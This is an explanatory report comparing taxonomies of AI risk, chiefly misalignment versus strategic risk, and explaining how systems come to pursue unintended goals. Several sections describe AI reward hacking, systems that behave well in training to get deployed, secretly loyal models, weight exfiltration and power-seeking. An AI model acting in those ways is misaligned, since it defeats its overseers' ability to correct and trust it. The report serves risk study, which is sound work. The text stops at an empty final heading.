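# Misalignment risk and strategic risk from advanced AI: how the two differ and why funders separate them

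## Where the distinction comes from

Misalignment risk is the risk that influential artificial intelligence (AI) systems will not reliably pursue the objectives intended by the people or organisations directing them (their operators). For example, a system managing a country's electricity might cut off the hospitals because its designers specified its goal badly. Strategic risk comes from how governments, companies and other powerful actors react to advanced AI and use it. It would include a government using a perfectly obedient system to silence its opponents.

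The terms "misalignment risk" and "strategic risk" come from *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk by Daniel Dewey (2017). Dewey was then the program officer in charge of AI risks at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large American funder. In the talk, he explained how the organisation thought about these risks and what it planned to fund.

### The funder and its problem

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and by then had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). The money has funded causes as varied as malaria vaccines, housing reform and farm animal welfare.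 It began making AI safety grants in 2015.

The organisation chooses causes before grants, and it compares them on three criteria: importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little money it already attracts) and tractability (how much more progress extra funding would bring). "AI" is too broad to score as a single cause. Job losses from self-driving lorries and the destabilisation of nuclear deterrence differ on all three criteria, so the dangers have to be separated before they can be scored.

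*Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Open Philanthropy's first look at the subject, already contained both halves of Dewey's scheme in rough form in 2015. Under "loss of control of advanced agents", staff put the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a very capable system with a seemingly harmless goal, such as making paperclips, might pursue it by seizing resources that people need. Under "peace, security, and privacy", they put mass surveillance, cyberattacks and the automation of military strategy. They noted that relations between nuclear powers could be upset if one country merely expected another to make such advances. Dario Amodei, who was then a researcher at Baidu and an adviser to the funder and now heads the AI company Anthropic, suggested that this might be one of the most serious and least studied risks. The research institutes most active at the time had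 concentrated on loss of control, so the second group of risks was getting much less attention.

### What "transformative AI" means

Both halves concern a particular kind of AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave the funder's term for it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and led it for many years, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a great deal to judgment, he added a more detailed test, which any one of three developments would satisfy:

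- AI systems that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives a transition of that size;
- AI systems that could do, for about what a human worker costs, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of its wages;
- a technology with AI at its core, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of such a transition itself.

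The definition of transformative AI is deliberately looser than those of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. Artificial general intelligence usually means a machine that can perform any intellectual task a person can, and superintelligence means an intellect that far exceeds humans in virtually every domain. Transformative AI doesn't have to be either. A system that only interpreted surveillance data might qualify if it changed the world enough. Karnofsky wanted to include such cases partly because their dangers could differ from those of a superintelligence. This matters for the distinction between the two risks because people could use a surveillance tool to do enormous harm even if the tool had no goals of its own.

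Readers tend to underestimate the scale of change that "transformative AI" refers to. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser complained that most people who encountered the definition took it for something like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences. To correct them, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than any around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

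In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, and admitted that the estimate rested largely on undocumented conversations with a small circle of technical advisers. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmaking reported in a September 2026 update, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, that many experts now think transformative AI may come within the next few years.

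### Karnofsky's three kinds of risk

Karnofsky then made the case for spending money in a separate 2016 post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which reused the title of the first investigation. He announced that the organisation would put more senior staff time into AI that year than into any other focus area. He expected AI's effects to be good on the whole, and sorted the dangers into three groups.

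*Misuse risks* arise because AI could speed up the development of an enormously powerful technology, which authoritarians, terrorists or others seeking power might then acquire. Karnofsky thought the potential damage was "nearly limitless".

*Accident risks* arise because capable systems are likely to pursue the goals people assign them in effective, unexpected and hard-to-understand ways. Harm might result if programmers formally specify a different goal from the one they intend, if a system fails to notice that its circumstances have changed, or if it has some other technical fault. Testing might not reveal the problem, since the bad behaviour could appear only in complicated real-world situations. Karnofsky did not think a globally catastrophic accident was very likely, because people would try to prevent one, but he thought the stakes were high enough for a modest probability to matter.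 He found that people in the field disagreed widely about that probability.

The *other risks* stem from the widespread use of AI, without any particular accident or misuse. His main example was automation, which could worsen inequality and leave many people with worse jobs or none. He gave three reasons for being less likely to work on these risks: they would probably develop gradually, so society could respond along the way; the damage would be less extreme, and especially less likely to be a global catastrophe; and other people were already giving them somewhat more attention.

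Two of those reasons are the funder's own criteria of importance and neglectedness. The ranking is therefore a judgment about where a philanthropist's money would do the most good, and a government responsible for employment could accept every premise and still put unemployment first. Karnofsky called the ranking tentative and said it could easily change. Later writers have argued that harm that is no one's fault in particular should be a separate category, called structural risk, and that some of it could be catastrophic.

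The list also guided the search for grants. Karnofsky saw few that were ready to make, so the organisation would have to help create the expertise it wanted to fund. He wanted people who understood machine learning to do technical research on accident risks, while for misuse risks he wanted institutions with policy expertise to work out how governments, companies and individual researchers should react in different scenarios.

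### Dewey's two categories

A year later, Dewey started from a slide showing the energy people used before and during the Industrial Revolution. Traditional biofuels such as wood had supplied most of it, but their share became very small as new sources took over. Dewey suggested that human influence on the world might follow a similar pattern. Most of what people do could come to flow through AI systems, "hopefully acting on our behalf". Such systems might carry out scientific research, or run companies, charities and parts of government by themselves.

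If influence shifts on that scale, powerful actors have a great deal to gain or lose. Dewey defined strategic risks as those that major, influential actors could cause by how they react to the prospect of transformative AI and how they choose to use it. Countries and industries might see a chance to gain influence, which could lead to arms races between governments, development races between companies, or pre-emptive conflict, in which one side attacks before its rival gets too far ahead. A government or company that gained a strong lead might use it for its own benefit and against the interests of most people, changing how the world distributes resources and rights. Dewey called this misuse and classed it as a strategic risk. He discussed strategic risks first in the talk because he thought the effective altruism community, the movement of donors and researchers he was addressing, had historically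 given them less emphasis.

Dewey defined misalignment risks as situations in which most human influence flows through AI systems and people cannot make those systems reliably pursue the objectives their operators intend. A system might misinterpret what its operators want, or act unreliably in conditions nobody had anticipated. To illustrate, Dewey showed a photograph of a panda that was an adversarial example, an image crafted to make an AI system decide wrongly. Researchers train image classifiers to label pictures as a person would, yet it is not hard to construct a picture that a classifier gets wrong in a way no person would. Dewey added that this kind of fragility is only a simple instance of the problem. Mislabelling a panda is harmless, but the same gap between intention and behaviour becomes more dangerous as more depends on the system, which is why the definition mentions influence.

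In this report, an aligned system is one that reliably pursues what its operators intend, which follows Dewey's usage. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano used a weaker definition, describing "intent alignment" as the property that an AI "is trying to do what you want it to do". A system that tries to help but does so unreliably would be aligned by Christiano's definition but not by Dewey's. Neither definition requires the operator to have good intentions. Ajeya Cotra, of Open Philanthropy, argued in the title of a post included in Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* that "aligned" should not be a synonym for "good". If an aligned system causes harm by doing what a dictator wants, that harm is a strategic risk, and better alignment research would not remove it.

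### How the line moved between 2016 and 2017

Dewey's misalignment risks were largely the same as Karnofsky's accident risks. Dewey still used the older word in passing, when he remarked that a race would make accidents more likely because time and money spent on safety are not spent on racing. He made a larger change to how risks from human actions were grouped. Karnofsky had listed misuse by itself and mentioned racing only as something that could make accidents worse. Dewey grouped racing, conflict and misuse by powerful actors together, reasoning that all of them depend on the policies and strategies those actors adopt.

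| Danger | Open Philanthropy, 2015 | Karnofsky, 2016 | Dewey, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system pursues a goal its operators did not intend | Loss of control of advanced agents | Accident risk | Misalignment risk |
| A government uses AI to dominate others | Peace, security, and privacy | Misuse risk | Strategic risk |
| Rivals race each other to develop AI | No separate heading | Makes accidents likelier | Strategic risk; also makes accidents likelier |
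| Terrorists use AI as a weapon | Peace, security, and privacy | Misuse risk | No clear place |
| Automation destroys jobs | Other potential concerns | Other risks | No category of its own |

The regrouping left gaps. Terrorists, prominent in the 2016 list, hardly fit the description "major, influential actors", and in the talk a lone attacker came up only when someone asked whether AI research should be open or secret. Unemployment also no longer had its own heading. When a questioner raised it, Dewey said he had no good answer, and he treated it as a strategic question to the extent that job losses might provoke governments into a dramatic response to AI.

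The new grouping more closely matched the people the funder hoped to support. Dewey wanted to build up two fields of experts, and thought the misalignment field was much easier to find than the strategy field.

### The terms that funders use now

The term "transformative AI" caught on. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) records that it was gaining ground among scholars, and in October 2025 the funder renamed its whole AI programme Navigating Transformative AI. The pair "misalignment risk" and "strategic risk" never became universal. Even in 2017, others used different terms for the same subject. The political scientist Allan Dafoe gave a talk calling for research on "AI grand strategy" (Dafoe, 2017), and Helen Toner, presenting the same funder's work, distinguished technical AI safety research from AI strategy and policy (Toner, *The Open Philanthropy Project's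 work on AI risk*).

The wording that prevailed is closer to Toner's. When the programme took its new name, Open Philanthropy's *AI Program Update* (2025) listed its lines of work as technical AI safety research, AI governance and policy, and capacity building, which means training and supporting people for both. AI governance means making and studying the norms, laws, policies and institutions that affect how people develop and use AI. EA Funds, which makes smaller and earlier grants, also named technical AI safety and AI governance as the main focus of the fund it launched in 2026. The word "strategic" still appears, but less prominently. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for governance work, with a deadline in January 2026, lists "strategic analysis" after policy, law and international coordination.

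These newer labels describe kinds of work, whereas Dewey's described dangers, and the two sets do not match exactly. Technical safety research is mostly aimed at misalignment. Governance covers most of what Dewey meant by strategic risk, but it also includes, for instance, laws that require companies to test their systems for misalignment.

The recent label "extreme power concentration" does name a danger, the possibility that a small group of people will use AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. Dewey would have classed this as misuse by powerful actors. In 2026 the donor advisory group Longview Philanthropy issued a *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which required applicants to focus on this problem "rather than adjacent issues like AI safety or existing inequalities".

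## How a danger is sorted into one category or the other

Dewey's definitions lead to two questions that anyone can ask about a harmful event, real or imagined:

- Did the AI system do what its operators intended?
- Would the harm remain if every AI system were perfectly aligned with its operators?

A danger is a misalignment risk if both answers are "no". It is a strategic risk if both answers are "yes" and the harm comes from the choices of a government, a company or another powerful actor.

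The two questions usually give the same answer, but asking about intentions works better when an AI system causes the harm directly than when people cause it in reaction to AI. In the second case, there may be no system whose behaviour anyone could examine. Imagining a world of perfectly aligned systems covers both cases, and a funder can use it to see which dangers would remain if alignment research succeeded completely. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) poses catastrophic risks, but that aligned AGI also creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by humans.

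### Six cases

| Case | Did the system do what its operators intended? | Would the harm remain under perfect alignment? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding system games its objective | No | No | Misalignment risk |
| A leader stages a coup with obedient AI | Yes | Yes | Strategic risk |
| A state launches a nuclear strike because it fears a rival's AI | Yes, if any system acted at all | Yes | Strategic risk |
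| A terrorist gets help from a chatbot | The terrorist's intentions, yes; the company's, no | Depends on who counts as the operator | Unclear |
| A company in a hurry releases a system that fails | No | No | Misalignment risk, with a strategic cause |
| A model is secretly loyal to one executive | The executive's intentions, yes; the company's, no | Depends on who counts as the operator | Unclear |

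The first three cases are easy to sort. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary coding system whose developers reward it whenever they use its work. It learns to get code accepted rather than to write good code, and it takes shortcuts when reviewers are unlikely to notice. Nobody wanted this, and a system that shared the developers' aim would not do it. In the coup, by contrast, better alignment would only make the AI more useful to the plotters.

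The nuclear case is clearly a strategic risk, though for a less obvious reason. Suppose that AI lets one country track another's missile submarines, and the second country strikes first in a crisis because it fears losing its means of retaliation. The tracking systems worked as their operators intended, and the missiles need not involve AI at all. The war would therefore still happen even if every AI system were perfectly aligned.

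The terrorist's chatbot is harder to place because it has two operators. The company that runs it wants it to refuse requests for help with weapons, and the user wants it to comply, so perfect alignment would have closed off this route to an attack only if the chatbot were aligned with the company. The category also depends on how the company distributes the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers cannot recall a model once they have published its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily. A terrorist running a private copy is arguably its only operator, so perfect alignment would not prevent the harm. Even then, terrorism has no clear place in Dewey's scheme.

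The model with a secret loyalty raises the same difficulty inside a company. If the company is the operator, the model has a hidden goal its operator never intended, and engineers could look for it as they would for any other hidden goal. If the executive is the operator, the model obeys its operator completely, and the executive is using it to gain power. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first calls for technical inspection of the model and the second for checks on what executives can order.

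Suppose a company skips safety tests to beat a competitor, and its system then behaves in a way nobody wanted. This hasty release is a misalignment risk by both questions, but that category leaves out the competitive pressure behind it, which belongs to the strategic side. A funder who looked only at the category might pay for better tests, which a company under the same pressure might also skip.

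### The last step in a causal chain

The division between accidents and misuse, which is older than the two questions, has the same weakness. It had become the usual way to sort the dangers of AI by 2019, when Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticized it in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They argued that both labels tend to pick out only "the last step in a causal chain", meaning the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved unexpectedly. Policy then concentrates on that step, and governments write ethical guidelines for engineers, restrict obviously dangerous technologies and punish culprits. The chain that leads to a disaster is often much longer and offers more places to intervene.

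Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the outbreak of the First World War as their example. European railway timetables interlocked so tightly that a country had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis into a general war, even though many of the decisions behind it were defensive. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, so neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes what the railways contributed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged that historians and political scientists still debate how much the railways mattered. The example shows how a technology could do this kind of harm, but not how often that happens.

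Zwetsloot and Dafoe told such cases apart by comparing the remedies that each way of thinking suggests. Someone who thinks in terms of misuse asks how to change a malicious person's motives or access to the technology, while someone who thinks in terms of accidents asks how to make an engineer more patient, competent or cautious. Both expect that changing one agent's behaviour would make harm much less likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a "structural perspective" for situations in which such a change would leave the risk about the same. They compared these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set off the snow.

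The perspective covers both how AI can change the conditions in which people compete and how existing competition can change the way people build and use AI. The nuclear case, one of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples, is of the first kind. AI might also favour very large companies and so create monopolies, or make personal data so easy to collect and sell that privacy erodes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe explain a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018 partly by the effect of competition on how AI is built and used, and the hasty release in the table follows the same pattern.

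Structural risk and strategic risk partly overlap. Races and pre-emptive wars usually belong to both, because a single company or country that held back might lose to a less careful rival. A coup is a strategic risk but often not a structural one, because there is an identifiable culprit whose removal would make a difference. The gradual loss of privacy can be a structural risk even if no powerful actor makes a decisive choice about transformative AI.

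The one-agent test also depends on which agents one considers. A company in a race may be unable to reduce the danger alone, but a national legislature is arguably a single agent, and it can change the incentives of every company under its laws. A race that looks structural to the company can therefore look preventable to the government. Zwetsloot and Dafoe made the related point that competition between countries is harder to manage because no legitimate authority stands above them.

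Discussions of misuse had drawn on experts in fields such as biotechnology, and discussions of accidents had drawn on machine learning scientists and engineers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concluded that social scientists and historians should also work on the problem, since many of these scholars study how wars, segregation or climate change can come about without anyone necessarily wanting them.

### The dispute over "accident" and "misuse"

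In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger wanted to go further and stop dividing the risks into accidents and misuse. He thought the large majority of existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) was structural, "like climate change". He expected companies to release AI recklessly unless regulation stops them, because other people bear much of the harm.

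Krueger argued that "accident" and "misuse" both misdescribe such a disaster. "Accident" makes it sound unpredictable, which excuses developers who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did. "Misuse" suggests that someone set out to destroy the world. Krueger wrote that hardly anyone wants that, but most people are selfish enough to accept some existential risk in return for a large personal benefit. He later clarified that he objected mainly to presenting the two words as the only alternatives.

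Rohin Shah, who later became first author of the Google DeepMind paper on AGI safety, replied that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought that calling a problem with a company's product an "accident" can lead people to ask why the company did not deal with it, whereas "structural" suggested to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that people who focused on developers' failings would conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and would overlook their incentives to be less careful.

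Part of this disagreement is about the connotations of "accident", and examples of usage cannot settle it because people evidently use the word both ways. Another participant, Steven Byrnes, tried to separate the words from the substance by distinguishing an AGI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who turned it on from one that kills everyone because those people wanted it to. He said newcomers often assume that any talk of extinction refers to deliberate killing, so a way to mark the difference is helpful. His distinction is close to asking whether the system did what its operators intended.

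"Accident" and "misuse" don't cover every danger. In the exchange that followed Krueger's post, Byrnes accepted this and gave the example of two countries that go to war with AGIs on both sides, killing humanity in the crossfire. He would not necessarily call either country a bad actor or its use of AI misuse. The war fits much better under strategic risk, which requires powerful actors but not malicious ones.

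The two questions work less well for a case Rob Bensinger raised, in which someone tries to become dictator with AI but fails to align it. Bensinger counted this as an accident, reasoning that the would-be dictator's wishes make no difference if the system does not carry them out. The system did fail to do what its operator intended. But with perfect alignment the dictator would have succeeded, and one disaster would have replaced another, so anyone who asks whether "the harm" would remain has to say which harm they mean.

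In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone described structure as first and foremost a perspective that people can take on any risk. On this view, both accidents and misuse can have structural causes. For example, researchers who want recognition may publish a language model that other people then use to spread misinformation. It makes little sense to ask what share of existential risk from AI is structural, because the perspective applies to all of it. They suggested asking instead how important structural causes are to a given risk, or how much a change in incentives would reduce it compared with other measures.

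They thought two groupings were useful. One is AI risks with structural causes, such as companies cutting corners on safety. The other is risks that hardly seem to be about AI but that AI makes worse, such as nuclear war or the spread of dangerous biotechnology. Both groupings can include accidents and misuse.

Clarke later doubted that the categories helped much. In a reply to a reader, Clarke wrote that dividing the risks this way "mostly just introduces unnecessary/confusing abstraction". Things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture. One could call a disaster an accident if it came mostly from incompetence, misuse if mostly from malice, and structural if mostly from incentives, but Clarke found it unclear what "mostly" would mean.

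One proposal in the same discussion is to borrow a scale from law that runs from intent, through known side effects, recklessness and negligence, to an accident that nobody could be expected to foresee. This scale measures blame, not how the harm came about. Whether the company that skipped its safety tests was reckless or merely negligent, its system would have failed in the same way.

Dewey's terms avoid some of this trouble. "Misalignment" describes a system, whether or not its developers are at fault, and a strategic risk can arise without anyone intending harm. But Krueger's worry about incentives still applies. A reader who learns that a disaster was a case of misalignment may conclude that the solution is purely technical, even if a solution already existed and nobody applied it because of competition.

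### How current schemes divide the risks

Two widely used schemes have more than two categories, and each serves a different purpose. The scheme from Google DeepMind is part of a company's plan for building AGI without severe harm to humanity. Dafoe is one of the paper's co-authors, and the structural perspective reappears in it as a category. Shah and colleagues grouped dangers by the measures that would prevent them, which led them to ask who, if anyone, has bad intentions:

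- *Misuse*: a user deliberately gets an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intentions.
- *Misalignment*: the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
- *Mistakes*: the system causes such harm without knowing it. An AI agent running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance.
- *Structural risks*: people, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully, and no change to a single person's behaviour or a single system would have prevented it.

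In its technical sense here, "knowingly" covers any harm whose cause lies in the system or its training, such as a badly chosen reward, even if the system could not put that cause into words. The paper contrasts this with a system that jokes about death with no way to know that the user is at a funeral. The joke counts as a mistake because its harm depends on facts outside the system. Dewey's misalignment risk, like Karnofsky's accident risk, is broad enough to include both kinds of failure. Google DeepMind (2025) still used the older word when announcing the paper, listing "accidents" where the paper has "mistakes".

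The plan covers only misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues left out mistakes because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, to make severe harm from them much less likely. They left out structural risks because these often require new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is poorly placed to create. This is a reasonable boundary for a technical plan, but it excludes much of what Dewey called strategic risk. Shah and colleagues wrote that technical solutions are "only half of the picture" and that effective governance is also needed, partly to keep competition from lowering safety standards.

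The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, sorts AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use means deliberately using AI to cause harm. Malfunctions are failures or unexpected behaviour, from made-up facts to systems that escape human control. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for the danger that general-purpose AI models will cause large-scale harm.

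| Danger | Dewey | Shah and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system pursues a goal its developer did not intend | Misalignment risk | Misalignment | Malfunctions |
| A system fails because it lacks information | Misalignment risk | Mistakes (set aside) | Malfunctions |
| A terrorist uses AI to prepare an attack | No clear place | Misuse | Malicious use |
| A developer's own leaders use AI to seize power | Strategic risk | No clear place | Malicious use, but no section of its own |
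| Rival countries race or strike first | Strategic risk | Structural risks (set aside) | No section of its own |
| Automation destroys jobs | No category of its own | Structural risks (set aside) | Systemic risks |

The table matches each danger to the definitions, but real events will often fall under several headings. Both newer schemes allow for this, and neither is presented as exhaustive. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it copy its weights out of the company. In such a case, they recommend starting with the protections against both misuse and misalignment.

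Their definitions don't clearly cover a seizure of power by the developer's own leaders. It isn't misuse, because misuse has to go against the developer's intentions, and it isn't misalignment or a mistake if the system does what the developer wants. It also isn't clearly structural when a few identifiable people are responsible. The definitions suit a company that is protecting its systems from outsiders and from the systems' own faults, but they are much less useful to someone who wants protection from the company.

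The 2026 edition of the international report concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops several subjects that the 2025 edition covered, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Its chapter on systemic risks has only two sections, on jobs and on human autonomy, which here means people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. None of the report's eight sections on risks is mainly about coups, arms races or nuclear deterrence, so a policymaker who relied on the headings could easily overlook most of what Dewey meant by strategic risk.

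Loss of control also falls into more than one of the report's categories. Bengio and colleagues put it under malfunctions when AI systems actively escape human control. But it can also happen gradually, as people come to rely on AI for too many decisions, and the report discusses this kind partly under human autonomy. Bengio and colleagues also note that someone might deliberately instruct a system to undermine human control. The report covers this case under malfunctions, even though the system would be doing what its operator intended.

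Their definition of misalignment is also wider than Dewey's. A system counts as misaligned if it tends to act against the intentions of its developers, its users, a particular community or society as a whole, depending on the context. If society's intentions are the standard, even a system that faithfully carries out a dictator's orders could be misaligned.

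## How AI systems come to pursue goals nobody intended, and the research this calls for

An AI system can come to pursue a goal its operators never wanted even when nobody is malicious or especially careless. Developers have to turn what they want into an objective a machine can optimise, and the objective usually leaves something out. A system that optimises strongly then exploits the omission. In unfamiliar situations, a system can also pursue goals that did not show during training.

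*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, describes this mechanism and sets out the argument that it could end in catastrophe. Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour more narrowly than Dewey does, as unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading system that tries to make money but misjudges a share price has the right goal, so it is incompetent rather than misaligned. Carlsmith compares misalignment to an employee stealing from the company, as opposed to giving a bad presentation.

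### An objective that leaves something out

Developers can write an objective by hand or have the system learn it from people's ratings. Either way, they give it a proxy that usually, but not always, matches what they want. In one of Carlsmith's examples, programmers rewarded a system in a boat-racing game for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. In another, people rated a simulated hand on how well it grasped an object, and it learned to move so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Human feedback therefore doesn't remove the problem, because ratings are a good guide only as long as the raters can understand what the system is doing.

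These cases were easy to notice and fix, but Carlsmith expected the problem to get harder as systems improve. People want advanced AI partly because it can find solutions they would not have thought of, and they cannot foresee how such solutions will depart from what they meant.

An AI system might understand what people want and still not act on it. A very capable system will probably need to understand people anyway, so the difficulty is getting it to pursue what they want.

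### How optimisation widens the gap

The option with the best score tends to be one whose score is too high by chance. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions. Suppose that three projects are all worth zero, and an analyst estimates each with a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, so the analyst should expect to be disappointed even though no single estimate is biased.

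An AI system that searches through many more options makes the effect larger. Suppose it picks one plan from 1,000 by a score, and the score is the plan's true value V plus an error X. V and X are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for this situation. With averages of zero, it becomes:

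expected true value of a plan with score s = s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

Both variances are 1, so the expected true value is half the score. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, and the largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.24. The winning score therefore averages about 4.6, and the winner's true value about 2.3. Choosing by true value instead would give a plan worth about 3.24 on average.

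The outcome is very different if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. The last two columns below show results for the same true values, but with errors drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with two degrees of freedom). The winning scores in these columns are medians, because a few enormous scores would distort the average.

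| Plans compared | Winning score, normal error | Winner's expected true value | Winning score, heavy-tailed error | Winner's expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 9 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 27 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 850 | less than 0.01 |

A longer search widens the gap between a plan's score and its value. It still finds better plans if the scoring errors are normally distributed, but if the errors are heavy-tailed, scores rise far higher while value falls, until the top-scoring plan is no better than one picked at random.

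Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *When Is Goodhart Catastrophic?*, a mathematical post on the Alignment Forum, explains that when value and error are normally distributed, a very high score most likely combines a moderate amount of each, because extreme values of either are so rare. If errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score more likely comes from one extreme error.

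Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this result and applied it to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a reward model to predict people's ratings and then train a language model to score well on it, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, the language model can earn an enormous reward while barely straying from the original and being no more useful. But the scores from the two open-source reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed, so this failure is more of a concern for future reward models than for those two.

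The assumption that errors are independent of true value is also doubtful. A critic of the Alignment Forum post gave the example of an expert judging research proposals, whose errors may look random for ordinary proposals but not for one that contains superhumanly clever manipulation. The post's discussion also includes a case in which smaller errors lead to worse choices. If mediocre plans have noisy scores and excellent plans have exact ones, the very highest scores all belong to mediocre plans.

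Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its judgments. They then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The score from the large model, which counted as the truth, rose at first and then fell. When they generated many answers and kept the one that scored best, the true score followed the formula:

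R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β), and further optimisation lowers it. Independent normal errors cannot produce this fall, because the true value would then always rise with the score. Gao and colleagues concluded that the errors had a different distribution or that something besides random noise was involved. More training data for the reward model reduced the problem.

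### Goals that training does not reveal

Even an objective that captures exactly what people want may not become the system's own goal, because most machine learning searches for a system that performs well rather than setting its goals directly. In an example Carlsmith used, developers train a system to reach the exit of a maze, and a green arrow happens to mark the exit in every training maze. The system might learn to find the exit or to find the arrow, with the same training scores either way. The difference would show only in a maze where the arrow is somewhere else.

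Evolution is a similar case. It selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans came to want things that used to go along with this, such as sex and status, and many now use birth control.

Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* (2021) separates two problems. *Inadequate feedback* means that people cannot judge a system's behaviour well enough to reward the right things. *Competent misgeneralisation* means that the feedback was good, but in a new situation the system keeps its abilities and pursues the wrong goal. Better ratings would help with the first problem but might not help with the second. Both problems are more worrying when they involve deception. A system trained on inadequate feedback might misbehave subtly during training, in ways that look good to its raters. A system that misgeneralises might behave well throughout training because that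 makes it more likely to be deployed, and then pursue its own goals.

### From a wrong goal to a catastrophe

Most wrong goals would not threaten humanity. Carlsmith imagined an AI system that is supposed to supply electricity to two towns but supplies only one in certain storms. This could do serious harm, but the system isn't trying to stop anyone from correcting it. He was concerned with systems that try to gain or keep power in ways their designers did not intend.

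He argued that such behaviour could follow from many different goals, because money, computing power and continued operation are useful for almost anything. This is called instrumental convergence. A simple version appeared when OpenAI trained two teams of AI players to play hide and seek. The players learned to seize and lock up blocks and ramps, although they were rewarded only for hiding and finding. This was a small simulated world, and nobody had tried to discourage the behaviour.

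Carlsmith then broke the argument for catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The argument concerns AI systems that would outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. They would also make plans and understand what gaining power over people would let them do.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's probability | Probability that all premises so far are true |
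|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that will not seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still seem attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
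| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith put the total probability at about 5%, then raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. He called the numbers unstable, and low and high guesses for the premises gave results from roughly 1% to 40%. Long chains of premises can also mislead, because people may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, which lowers the total as premises are added, and because a catastrophe could happen in a way the premises do not describe. Someone who now thinks such systems are certain to become possible, but otherwise agrees with Carlsmith's original estimates, would get about 8%.

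Carlsmith expected smaller failures to come first, and he thought they might lead to product recalls, new laws or even international bans. But he gave several reasons these responses could still fall short. AI capabilities might improve too fast for people to learn from early failures. Safe systems might cost more or work less well than risky ones, which would put careful developers at a disadvantage. A system with long-term goals might also behave well for years after deployment, until seeking power became worth the risk of discovery.

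### Objections and replies

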